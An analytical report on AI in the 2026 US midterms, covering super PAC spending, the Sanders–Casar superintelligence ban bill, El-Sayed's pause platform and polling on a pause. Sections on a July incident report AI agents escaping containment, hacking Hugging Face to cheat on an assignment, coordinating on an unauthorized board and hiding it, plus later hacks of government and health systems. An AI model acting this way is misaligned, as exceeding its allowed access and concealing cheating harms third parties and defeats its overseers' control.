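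Before the vote, many people treated the race as a test of whether a politician could take on the AI industry and survive politically, and Bores encouraged that view. He and others feared that a defeat would make cautious Democrats even less willing to challenge AI companies, as Nichols (2026) reported in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center of the AI Storm*.

NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result as a disappointment for Public First and one of the first victories in a competitive election for Leading the Future, the industry group that had opposed Bores. Any state legislator considering a bill like his had also seen that its sponsor could face industry opposition and lose.

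Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, disagreed. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". The attacks certainly made Bores better known in a crowded field, but Calvin left out the $18 million or more that others then spent in his favor, so the backlash alone can't explain his gains. Calvin also pointed out that Leading the Future had not celebrated. Asked about the loss, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework.

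Lasher's views make it even harder to call his win a victory for the industry. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported that he supported a moratorium on building data centers, which put him closer to Sanders on that issue than Bores was. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. Leading the Future had spent $8 million trying to stop Bores and would probably get a congressman with much the same position on AI regulation.

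Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought both networks had fallen short. He said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war in a Manhattan congressional race* (Rogelberg, 2026) that Public First had wanted to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Another article was headlined *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores ends in a draw* (2026).

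A draw is about right as a description of who gained, but the vote is weak evidence of what Manhattan Democrats think about AI. Lasher had the endorsements of Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg, and observers had expected him to win. He also campaigned on housing, affordability and standing up to Trump. Someone who wanted strict AI regulation could vote for either leading candidate, and since neither proposed a pause on frontier AI, their vote shares don't show how many voters would support one.

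Results in Utah the same day were just as mixed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, won his state Senate race after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. But Blake Moore, a Republican congressman who had declined to oppose a huge data center project, beat a challenger who had made the project a central issue.

### Why most of the advertisements left out AI

AI came up constantly in the Manhattan race, but most of the super PACs' advertisements elsewhere dealt with subjects such as health care and the cost of living. In Texas, Leading the Future spent more than $700,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate who promised on his website to ensure "America's AI dominance". The advertisement never mentioned AI, and its closest reference was a line about promoting "American technology investment here in Texas".

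The simplest reason is that the industry's position is unpopular. Bores had predicted that Leading the Future would not attack him over AI "because they're in the wrong", citing polls showing broad support for safety rules. He was mostly right, apart from the first advertisement. Vlasto didn't pretend that the ICE advertisement was about technology policy. "When we decide to engage in a race," he told Politico, "we're going to run the campaign that's most effective."

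AI also ranked low among voters' concerns. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, it came 29th out of 39 issues, although it was rising faster than any other. Public First therefore also had a reason to talk about other issues, even though public opinion was on its side.

The super PACs could leave AI out because much of their message was for politicians, who know who is paying and why. Kovacevich described the strategies as partly "about sending a signal to other politicians" that Leading the Future may target them if they sponsor a bill without consulting the industry, and that Public First will protect them if they sponsor one. Molly White, a researcher who studies the technology industry, told NPR for *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on the law,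 but the winning side could use the result to threaten others.

The practice makes the election results hard to interpret. If an AI super PAC's advertisement about health care helps a candidate win, the victory doesn't show what voters want done about AI, though the new member of Congress may be grateful to the super PAC.

### The primary records

By early July, the two networks had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates, according to CNBC. Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million and Public First $20 million. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported, 25 had won their primaries and two had not yet faced voters. Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman seeking a House seat in Illinois, had lost despite $1.43 million in advertising from the group. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

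Two groups that disagree about regulation would be unlikely to both have such records if voters were choosing between their positions. But the groups chose similar candidates. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who overwhelmingly beat their challengers. Backing an incumbent with a safe seat improves a group's record whether or not its money changes any votes. The money may still buy access, since a member of Congress is more likely to take a call from a group that helped.

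To measure the effect of the spending, researchers would have to compare these candidates with similar ones who got no help, or focus on close races. Few races were close. In the two best known, Jackson lost with industry money supporting him, and Bores lost with industry money on both sides.

Leading the Future had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after sending $20 million to its two affiliates. Most of the spending was still to come in the general election.

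### Val Hoyle's endorsement

Some candidates found the support embarrassing. In May, Leading the Future endorsed Val Hoyle, a Democratic representative from Oregon, along with Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. Hoyle had used the words "outrageous" and "Big Tech backroom deal" to describe a White House attempt to override state AI laws, an attempt that Leading the Future had supported.

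When the AI news site Transformer asked Hoyle about the endorsement, she said that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people". Her spokesman said that she had not sought the endorsement and had learned of it only when the group published it. He added that she did not seek support from groups that "do not advance the common good".

Transformer then asked Leading the Future for comment, and Hoyle's office soon sent a friendlier statement, which it revised several times. In the last version, she said the group had endorsed her because it was trying "to build a broader coalition around AI regulation", and that she didn't believe in ignoring the industry. The endorsement had followed a questionnaire that Hoyle filled out for a nonprofit the super PAC funds, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*. Her spokesman said that,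 as far as her team knew, the group had spent nothing on her, but its affiliate Think Big had by then disclosed spending $292,419 on ads supporting her.

Hoyle was a strong favorite who hardly needed the help, and she evidently didn't want to offend either her voters or the super PAC. Opponents also attacked two candidates over support from Public First, which was on the other side: Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman who still won her primary, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for the House.

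### Advice to say nothing

Many Democrats avoided talking about AI. Bores told the New York Editorial Board in May that House leaders had "reportedly" advised candidates in competitive districts to stay off the subject because raising it would attract heavy spending against them. In The Nation he made the claim without "reportedly", writing that Democratic leadership had "already told competitive candidates to steer clear" of AI.

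Bores had an interest in telling this story, since he was presenting himself as the candidate who would not be intimidated, but it has some independent support. Futurism (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that party strategists had advised Democrats not to antagonize pro-AI groups. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser, told the newspaper that there was "definitely" a "chilling effect" on campaigns. Advice from strategists is weaker than an instruction from party leaders, and McMorrow, Bronin and others ignored it. Still, a candidate who worried that supporting safety tests might attract millions of dollars in attack ads had even more reason not to call for a pause.

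Bores kept working on the issue after his defeat. Later in the year, he joined Wiener and Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, in asking the leading AI companies to agree on a framework for pacing development, according to a press release from the California State Senate.

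## Candidates adopt a pause, August to October 2026

Alex Bores, who had never proposed a pause on frontier AI, lost his primary on 23 June. Eleven weeks later Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for one. El-Sayed's long and otherwise radical plan for the AI industry, published in June, had not included a pause. In the meantime, several AI companies had acknowledged that their systems had hacked other organizations, and Sanders had begun demanding a halt to AI development itself as well as to data center construction.

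### The OpenAI incident in July

In July, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the AI software company Hugging Face to look for the answers to an assignment OpenAI had given them, Axios reported. Independent testing groups later counted about 1,200 agents on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. The agents exchanged some 70,000 messages there in a week, and around 700 took part in the attack, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). They tried to hide the cheating, and in some messages they acknowledged that it went against what their supervisors had asked. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause*.

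Since 2023, campaigners had based their case for a pause mostly on forecasts. They could now point to an event with a real victim, which the company responsible had acknowledged. The messages also made the story easy to retell. Sanders quoted several of them, including "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" and "We should obey collective." These lines are weaker evidence than the break-in and the time OpenAI took to notice it, because a model trained on human writing can produce dramatic phrases whatever is going on inside it.

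By early September, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Sanders's office.

### Sanders calls for a pause

By August, Sanders was urging a pause on AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). On 3 September he renewed the demand in a post on X headed "Pause AI Development NOW", which opened with the agents' messages. He called for an immediate halt to advanced development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, in the United States and abroad. His March bill would have paused only data center construction, but he now wanted training paused.

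Sanders also cited the companies' own statements. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would halt development if they could no longer do it safely, and Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause or delay new models if they outpaced its safeguards. Sanders's office argued that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back this up. The companies could reply that the conditions for stopping had not been met. Outsiders cannot prove otherwise because each company judges that for itself, which is much of the reason Sanders wanted a law.

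Sanders's post quoted a description of the agents by Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI. In an early objection, Patel replied that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover. "Pause to do what?" he asked. He said he would support a pause just before AI systems began improving themselves rapidly, if developers used the time to make sure those systems were well monitored and reliably did what people intended. He also warned that computing hardware would keep accumulating during a pause. If it did, companies could train far larger models as soon as the pause ended, and the next jump in capability might be bigger than any the pause had prevented.

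Other members of Congress responded to the July incident with two bipartisan bills, both much weaker than the pause Sanders demanded. Neither would stop a training run. When George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, they cited an AI system's escape from its testing environment the month before. The bill would track how capable frontier systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own, according to the Whitesides office's press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. On the day of Sanders's post, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It calls for federal guidelines on deploying agents safely, which Common Dreams noted would be voluntary.

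### When the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act appeared

News reports differ on when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. On 3 September, Sanders's office announced "forthcoming legislation" and published a one-page summary. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported the same day that he had introduced it, although Axios noted that the full text was not yet available. The sponsors released the text on 23 September, and Roll Call still described the bill as "as-yet unnumbered" that afternoon. A bill gets its number when a member formally introduces it, so on 3 September there was only an announcement. Anyone who endorsed or attacked the bill before 23 September was reacting to a summary, and the sponsors changed an important definition before publishing the text.

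### What the bill would do

The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the text defines superintelligence as any system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The pause would apply to systems whose training took 10²⁵ or more operations, the figure PauseAI also used in 2024. It would start immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The sponsors' summary gives no final date. A president who opposed AI regulation would prolong the pause by leaving the department empty, and could end it soonest by quickly appointing officials who would write lenient rules.

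The Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including before release, with scientific and technical advice from a board of experts. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Current frontier models are above the threshold, so their developers would probably need a charter to keep selling them.

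The prison terms and the "corporate death penalty" would apply to anyone who tried to violate or get around either the pause or the ban. An executive who secretly continued a large training run could therefore face up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as one who built a superintelligent system. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

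The bill would also commit the United States to preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international deal. Hassabis and Amodei had set much the same condition when they spoke about slowing down. The sponsors chose to publish the text in the week of a state visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi.

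### Whether the ban covers AI that already exists

Taken literally, the "match or exceed" wording in the 3 September summary describes products that companies already sell. Frontier models write code, translate and answer exam questions at least as well as most people. The summary requires this performance across "a broad range" of tasks but does not specify how many, or whether the comparison is with an average adult or an expert.

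The published text is narrower, at least as Stan describes it. It drops "match" and replaces "a broad range" with "most", so a model that only equals people at many tasks would be legal. Much still depends on which people the model is compared with. A prosecutor could argue that a current frontier model already beats the average adult at most of the mental work a person can do at a keyboard, but the same model would probably fall short of the best human expert in each field.

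In remarks excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence differently, as AI so powerful that it goes "beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". Under that description, a ban would not apply to a company that can still shut its models down, however clever the models were. His description is probably closer to what most supporters of a ban have in mind, but a court would apply the bill's wording.

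The list of "precursor characteristics" is a bigger problem for the sponsors. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that by the sponsors' own account AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The argument is a good one, because Sanders's case for urgency rests on agents that broke out of their restrictions and hid what they were doing, and the list includes the ability to deceive humans. He can hardly cite those agents as proof of the danger and also maintain that his bill would leave similar models alone.

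The trouble this would cause depends on whether the list is a prohibition or a set of warning signs, and descriptions of the bill conflict. Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display the characteristics, according to Roll Call. Stan found that the sponsors' longer summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. According to the one-page summary, the department would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and would destroy only superintelligence itself. A company could retrain an offending model and keep selling it if removal is the remedy, but would have to withdraw the model if the list is a ban.

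Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors probably don't intend to abolish current chatbots. A more careful draft could fix the definitions, but the charter requirement would still give the department a good deal of power over existing products.

### A bill for candidates to endorse

The bill had little chance of passing a Republican Congress, but Sanders was also addressing candidates. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said on the day he unveiled it. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives in Congress also saw the ban as a priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates. Sanders had already been looking for allies beyond his party's left. In mid-September he briefed senators alongside AI experts and spoke at a conference that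 Steve Bannon attended.

Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, which helped candidates answer the charge that only people ignorant of the technology want to stop it. One, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Another, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, stressed that he wasn't speaking for his employer and thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Not everyone who shared these fears supported the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

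Better-known Democrats also preferred measures milder than a pause. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI the day before the bill came out. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had just signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described potential presidential candidates as rushing to show that they took AI seriously.

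### El-Sayed's plan for public ownership

El-Sayed, a 41-year-old epidemiologist who had appeared with Sanders in Detroit in May, first treated AI as a question of ownership. At the end of June he released *AI Under Democracy*. The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's* compared it with a bill Sanders had proposed earlier that month. Sanders wanted a one-time 50 percent tax on the country's biggest AI companies to raise an estimated $7 trillion for a public fund. El-Sayed said the public also needed "some control" of the companies.

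His plan would turn frontier AI companies into public benefit corporations, which have a legal duty to balance profit against the public interest. The public would elect or appoint most of their board members. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft would have to give up their stakes in frontier AI. Americans would own half the equity and receive a dividend. El-Sayed also wanted to ban some uses of AI, including denying people medical care and firing weapons without human control.

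The plan's safety proposals were fairly conventional. An agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration would evaluate models before companies deployed them, and companies would have to work with federal health and emergency agencies against biological threats. El-Sayed did not call for a pause.

El-Sayed's two main rivals for the nomination didn't call for a pause either. Mallory McMorrow proposed an apprenticeship program funded by a tax on the units of text that AI models process. Haley Stevens, the party establishment's favorite, had not released an AI plan. El-Sayed's victory in August shows that a candidate could propose to take half of the AI industry into public ownership and still win a contested primary. He took up the pause only after the primary, so his victory isn't evidence that Michigan Democrats wanted one.

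El-Sayed had expected the industry to spend against him. When The New Republic asked whether Bores's defeat worried him, he said he was no more afraid of AI super PACs than of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group that had already spent more than $2 million to support Stevens. "What's another hundred-million-dollar super PAC, I guess?" he added. Many Democrats were avoiding the issue of AI for fear of attack ads, but El-Sayed already had well-funded opponents and was campaigning against the influence of money in politics, so an attack from the AI industry would have suited his message.

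### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on social media that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward AI that could improve itself. He said people at these companies earnestly believed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt." He was presumably answering the common suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem more powerful, a motive harder to attribute to someone who has just resigned than to a chief executive.

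The next day, El-Sayed posted a video about Coxon, whom he described as "a guy you probably never heard of until today". He said Coxon had quit because he feared his work could end humanity, and called for a pause in advanced AI development. According to Common Dreams, El-Sayed now thought his earlier plan did not go far enough and was backing the pause Sanders had urged.

The July incident exposed a gap in El-Sayed's earlier plan. His proposed agency would have evaluated models before deployment, so it would have had no say over the internal exercise in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This is a good reason for someone who had relied on product approval to look for something stronger. It doesn't prove that a pause is necessary, since a government could also regulate how companies test and use AI internally, as Amodei proposed.

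In the video, El-Sayed talked about corporate greed and a race with China instead of making that argument. He said that the danger "certainly shouldn't sit with the richest, most powerful corporations in the world". The idea fitted easily into his existing campaign, which may be why he could adopt it in a day.

### AI Under Control

On 13 October the campaign published a full version of the proposal, *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026). More incidents had occurred by then. The platform opens with three incidents: the attack on Hugging Face, a later case in which OpenAI's agents meddled with the websites of three federal agencies, and another in which agents hacked Australia's public health system. It puts the odds that AI could end humanity within the next decade at "as high as 10%". Bores had used a similar number in May, when he argued for faster regulation and against stopping AI, so the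 estimate alone can't have decided either candidate's position on a pause.

The platform builds on the Sanders and Casar bill and promises to "go further where the bill stops". It would freeze the training and release of the most powerful systems. El-Sayed also adds a condition to those in the bill: "independent scientists must certify safety before the pause lifts". This brings his position closer to PauseAI's, because the pause would continue if the scientists were not satisfied, even if the government wrote its rules on time.

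El-Sayed would also delay new AI data centers, which partly addresses Patel's point about hardware accumulating during a halt. Companies could still fill their existing buildings with better chips, but they could not build dozens of new ones to prepare for the end of the pause.

The conditions are not entirely clear. The platform also calls for an end to "any further AI development" until guardrails "ensure all risks to human safety are eliminated", a standard no technology meets. Regulators approve drugs with known side effects when the benefits are large enough, and El-Sayed cites drug approval as a model. If scientists had to certify that no risk remained, the pause would be permanent. The shorter statement of the policy, which applies only to the most powerful systems and calls for "real safety rules and enforcement", is more workable and is probably what he meant. The platform does not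 specify a computing threshold, who would choose the scientists, or how many of them would have to agree.

It also calls for a permanent ban on recursive self-improvement, which Avachat describes as the process by which AI "takes control" of frontier research. The ban would be difficult to enforce. Whitesides's office notes that the largest labs increasingly use their own systems to write code, run experiments and drive research, so officials would have to decide when a research assistant had taken over. Amodei's proposal to make companies wait before using a new model for such work avoids that decision but allows the work to continue.

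Some of the other measures would make sense with or without a pause. Developers would have to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and hold regular drills to prove it, and data center operators would have to cut off access on a lawful order. A company would have 24 hours to tell the government if a system escaped its test environment or deceived its testers. El-Sayed also wants a cabinet-level safety agency, funded by industry fees, that could inspect labs and block releases. Its officials could never go on to profit from the companies they regulated.

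El-Sayed kept his June plan and added the pause to it, which creates a tension he has not resolved. Under the plan, Americans would own half of an industry whose value depends largely on building stronger AI, and they would receive dividends from it. A long pause would shrink those dividends, so the government would be under pressure to end it early. But board members chosen by the public might be less eager to race than the current ones, which could make a pause easier to maintain.

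### Mike Rogers's reply

El-Sayed's Republican opponent, the former congressman Mike Rogers, had dismissed concerns about AI as "fearmongering". El-Sayed quoted the word in his October platform to argue that Rogers could not be trusted with the issue. He linked to a news report from 18 June, nearly three months before El-Sayed called for a pause, so Rogers was rejecting worries about AI in general, not this proposal.

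El-Sayed also said that Rogers had up to $2.6 million invested in companies that stood to gain from the boom in AI and data centers. Many ordinary stock portfolios contain such companies, but the accusation let El-Sayed make the pause part of his case against wealthy interests. He also tied Rogers to Trump, who had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax". Michigan voters could choose between candidates who differed on how seriously to take the danger, but the two men argued little in public about the pause itself, such as how to enforce it or what China would do.

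### The AI Pact

Other candidates signed a pledge called the AI Pact. Its organizers belong to the Political Integrity Project, which campaigns against money in politics and has a similar pledge on that issue. The pact contains five promises about AI and data centers. Signers promise to advocate mandatory safety reviews for AI models and to support an "AI dividend" for workers. They also promise to protect the right of consumers and companies to sue over harm that models cause, and to support bans on tax breaks, "backroom deals" and excessive energy use for data centers.

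More than 15 candidates signed during the campaign. All were Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska against the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts. The Democrats included Gina Hinojosa, the party's candidate for governor of Texas, and Justin Pearson of Tennessee, who had become known for opposing pollution from SpaceX's data centers. Will Lawrence, who won a competitive primary in a Michigan district with strong opposition to data centers, had signed by the time the organizers publicized the list, possibly after his primary win.

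Candidates who sign the pact are not endorsing a pause, or even a data center moratorium. Daniel Lobo-Lewis, one of the founders, says the pact is meant as a "floor", with language mild enough for candidates with close ties to labor unions. Several unions support data centers for the construction jobs. Alexander McCoy, a progressive strategist, says candidates in swing seats are "laser-focused" on affordability and jobs and don't always want to rule out a project that might help. The organizers consulted AI safety groups when they wrote the promises, but their money comes from a progressive political action committee. Lobo-Lewis says no safety group or tech company funds the pact directly.

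The pact shows how far a larger group of candidates was willing to go. A law requiring safety reviews would be substantial, and companies that failed a review might have to delay a release. But a candidate could support every known promise in the pact and still want American companies to build stronger AI as fast as they safely could.

### Who backed a pause, and who backed less

El-Sayed is the clearest example of a 2026 candidate who campaigned on a pause. Casar is another, since he sponsored the bill and his House seat was up in November. Sanders was not on the ballot. The table separates them from candidates whose positions sound similar.

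| Position | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Pause on frontier AI and a superintelligence ban | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat, Senate, Michigan); Greg Casar (Democrat, House, Texas) |
| AI Pact, with mandatory safety reviews but no pause | Dan Osborn (independent, Senate, Nebraska); Gina Hinojosa (Democrat, governor, Texas); Justin Pearson (Democrat, Tennessee); Will Lawrence (Democrat, Michigan); more than ten others |
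| Data center moratorium, without a pause on AI development | Greg Abbott (Republican, governor, Texas); Tom Leonard (Republican, governor, Michigan); Micah Lasher (Democrat, House, New York) |
| Stricter rules for data centers | Ken Paxton (Republican, Senate, Texas) |

There is little sign that any Republican or independent running for a major office called for a halt to frontier training, or that anyone built a prominent campaign on a pause alone. Lesser-known candidates may have done either without attracting national attention.

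Osborn came closest among the independents to adopting a pause. "Calling a time-out right now doesn't seem like a horrible thing," he said, but he was answering a question about data centers, which he also credited with bringing jobs and infrastructure. He recalled meeting a "hardcore MAGA" voter at a town hall who agreed with him completely about AI and data centers, though they had little else in common. If such voters are common, an independent in a conservative state has good reason to talk about AI and data centers, and he doesn't need to specify what he would stop.

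Republicans were willing to defy Trump on data center construction. Trump enthusiastically supported data centers, but Abbott imposed a temporary moratorium on building them in Texas, where he said they had "dug their own grave". Hinojosa complained that Abbott hadn't gone far enough. Paxton, the state's attorney general, wanted to make data centers legally liable for chatbots that "undermine children's safety". In Congress, Harrigan and Lawler sponsored AI safety bills with Democrats, but those bills provided only for monitoring or voluntary guidelines.

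Republicans may have stopped there because voters can see and hear a data center and blame it for their electricity bills, and because a governor can stop one but can do much less about a training run in another state. Members of Congress could vote for a national pause, but they would have to defend it to constituents who had never seen a training run. Loyalty to Trump is at most part of the explanation, since some of these Republicans had already broken with him over data centers.

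## What voters say about a pause, and how much it moves votes

Most Americans tell pollsters they would support a pause on advanced AI, but very few choose a candidate because of it. Pollsters measure **support**, which side of an issue a voter takes, separately from **salience**, how much the issue affects the voter's choice of candidate. A policy with 68 percent support can win a candidate almost no votes if its supporters base their choice on grocery prices.

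### Polls on a pause and a superintelligence ban

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill within days of its announcement in September 2026. Common Dreams reported that 68 percent of the more than 1,300 respondents supported the proposal to temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence, while 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and third-party voters, and 63 percent among Republicans.

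The firm published these results on 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so it probably did most of the interviews before his warning could affect the answers. A bigger problem is that the question combined a pause with a ban. Voters who wanted only one had to accept or reject both, so 68 percent is not quite the share who want a pause.

At least one more candidate joined El-Sayed and Casar in calling for a pause that week. Will Lawrence, the Democratic nominee in Michigan's 7th District, also signed the AI Pact, which does not include a pause, but in a video on 10 September he called for "a pause on the development of AI models and data center construction".

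Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, cites two other September polls on AI, by the Wall Street Journal and Politico, as evidence that Americans "of all political stripes" favor a pause. He also says that in an October CNBC poll, most Americans, including 70 percent of Democrats, said American AI companies should pause on their own until Congress acts. Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founded the nonprofit Evitable to warn the public about AI. He wants an indefinite international moratorium, so he has a reason to read the results as support for a pause.

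CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This can be consistent with the Data for Progress result. Someone who wants AI to slow down may well support a temporary pause when the only other answer is to oppose it, but might choose slowing over stopping when offered both. If that explains the difference, the typical American may be closer to Amodei's pacing than to El-Sayed's platform.

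The public is also wary of superintelligence when asked about it on its own. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and found that 58 percent opposed companies building it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system. The firm defined superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", a higher bar than the bill's definition, which refers to "most" tasks.

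The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, published Bryson Gillette's earlier survey of 2,000 adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). This connection to campaigners doesn't make the firm's 2026 figure of 58 percent wrong, and that figure is lower than the support Data for Progress found for the bill.

### Safety rules and the difference between the parties

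Support is higher for measures weaker than a pause. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86 percent backed independent safety standards for AI companies, 18 points more than supported the Sanders and Casar bill. Different pollsters asked the two questions, so the gap is only a rough guide to how many people want rules but not a halt.

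Quinnipiac also found that 73 percent were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. A pause might help with that too, but campaigners have argued mainly from the danger of losing control of AI, which worries the public less.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. Earlier that month, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) had reported that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. The polls sampled different groups and may have offered different answers,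 which probably explains the 14-point gap better than a shift in opinion over a couple of weeks.

In *Trump and AI* (2026), 76 percent of likely voters put safety ahead of innovation and 12 percent put innovation first. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in June and July that 68 percent of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both polls also broke their results down by party.

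| Position | Sample | All | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | More than 1,300 likely voters, early September | 68% | 72% | 63% | Common Dreams |
| Put safety ahead of innovation | 1,007 likely voters, 15–16 September | 76% | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
| AI is developing too fast | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | 64% | 76% | 54% | Labow |
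| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 1,320 people, June–July | 68% | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The parties are only nine points apart on the bill but 22 points apart on whether the government has done too little. A likely reason is that Republicans can support a new law without criticizing Trump, but faulting the government's record means criticizing him because he runs it. Even so, more than half of Republicans said the government had done too little.

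Neither party had a clear lead on AI nationally in September. According to Labow, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job. Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy, commenting on a poll from the same week, said independents were siding with Democrats on AI. This is consistent with Labow's figures, because independents can distrust both parties and still lean toward the Democrats when they have to pick one.

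### How wording changes the answer

Support for a pause can depend more on the alternative offered than on the pause itself. In a June survey of likely voters, 66 percent preferred required safety standards and 21 percent preferred a ban on more powerful systems, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. Campaigners and AI companies could therefore each quote an accurate figure from the same survey to support their position.

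The AI Policy Institute interviewed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The institute has a stake in the results. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* describes the institute's mission as educating people about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI", and the institute has a sister group that does advocacy. It prefers a policy closer to required standards than to a ban, and its headline finding favors standards. But the difference between 21 and 63 percent is far too large to be sampling error, and it comes from a simple change that any pollster could repeat.

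The alternatives voters face also differ between elections. El-Sayed's opponent, Mike Rogers, had dismissed worries about AI, so a Michigan voter who cared about the issue faced something like a choice between a temporary ban and no regulation. A pause might do much worse in a Democratic primary against someone who wanted mandatory safety tests. El-Sayed did not face that comparison because he adopted his pause proposal after the primary.

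Opponents of a pause argue that China would use it to catch up, so a poll question that leaves China out may exaggerate support. But Democrats seem largely unmoved by this argument. In the CNBC poll that Krueger cites, 70 percent of them wanted American companies to pause alone, almost the same as the 72 percent who supported the bill in the Data for Progress poll. The comparison is loose because CNBC asked about companies stopping, while Data for Progress asked about a law that would also ban superintelligence.

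Competition with China also ranks fairly low among the public's goals for AI policy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. In an earlier AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, a large majority rejected racing ahead without regulation to compete with China. However, someone could reject having no domestic rules at all and still oppose a one-sided pause.

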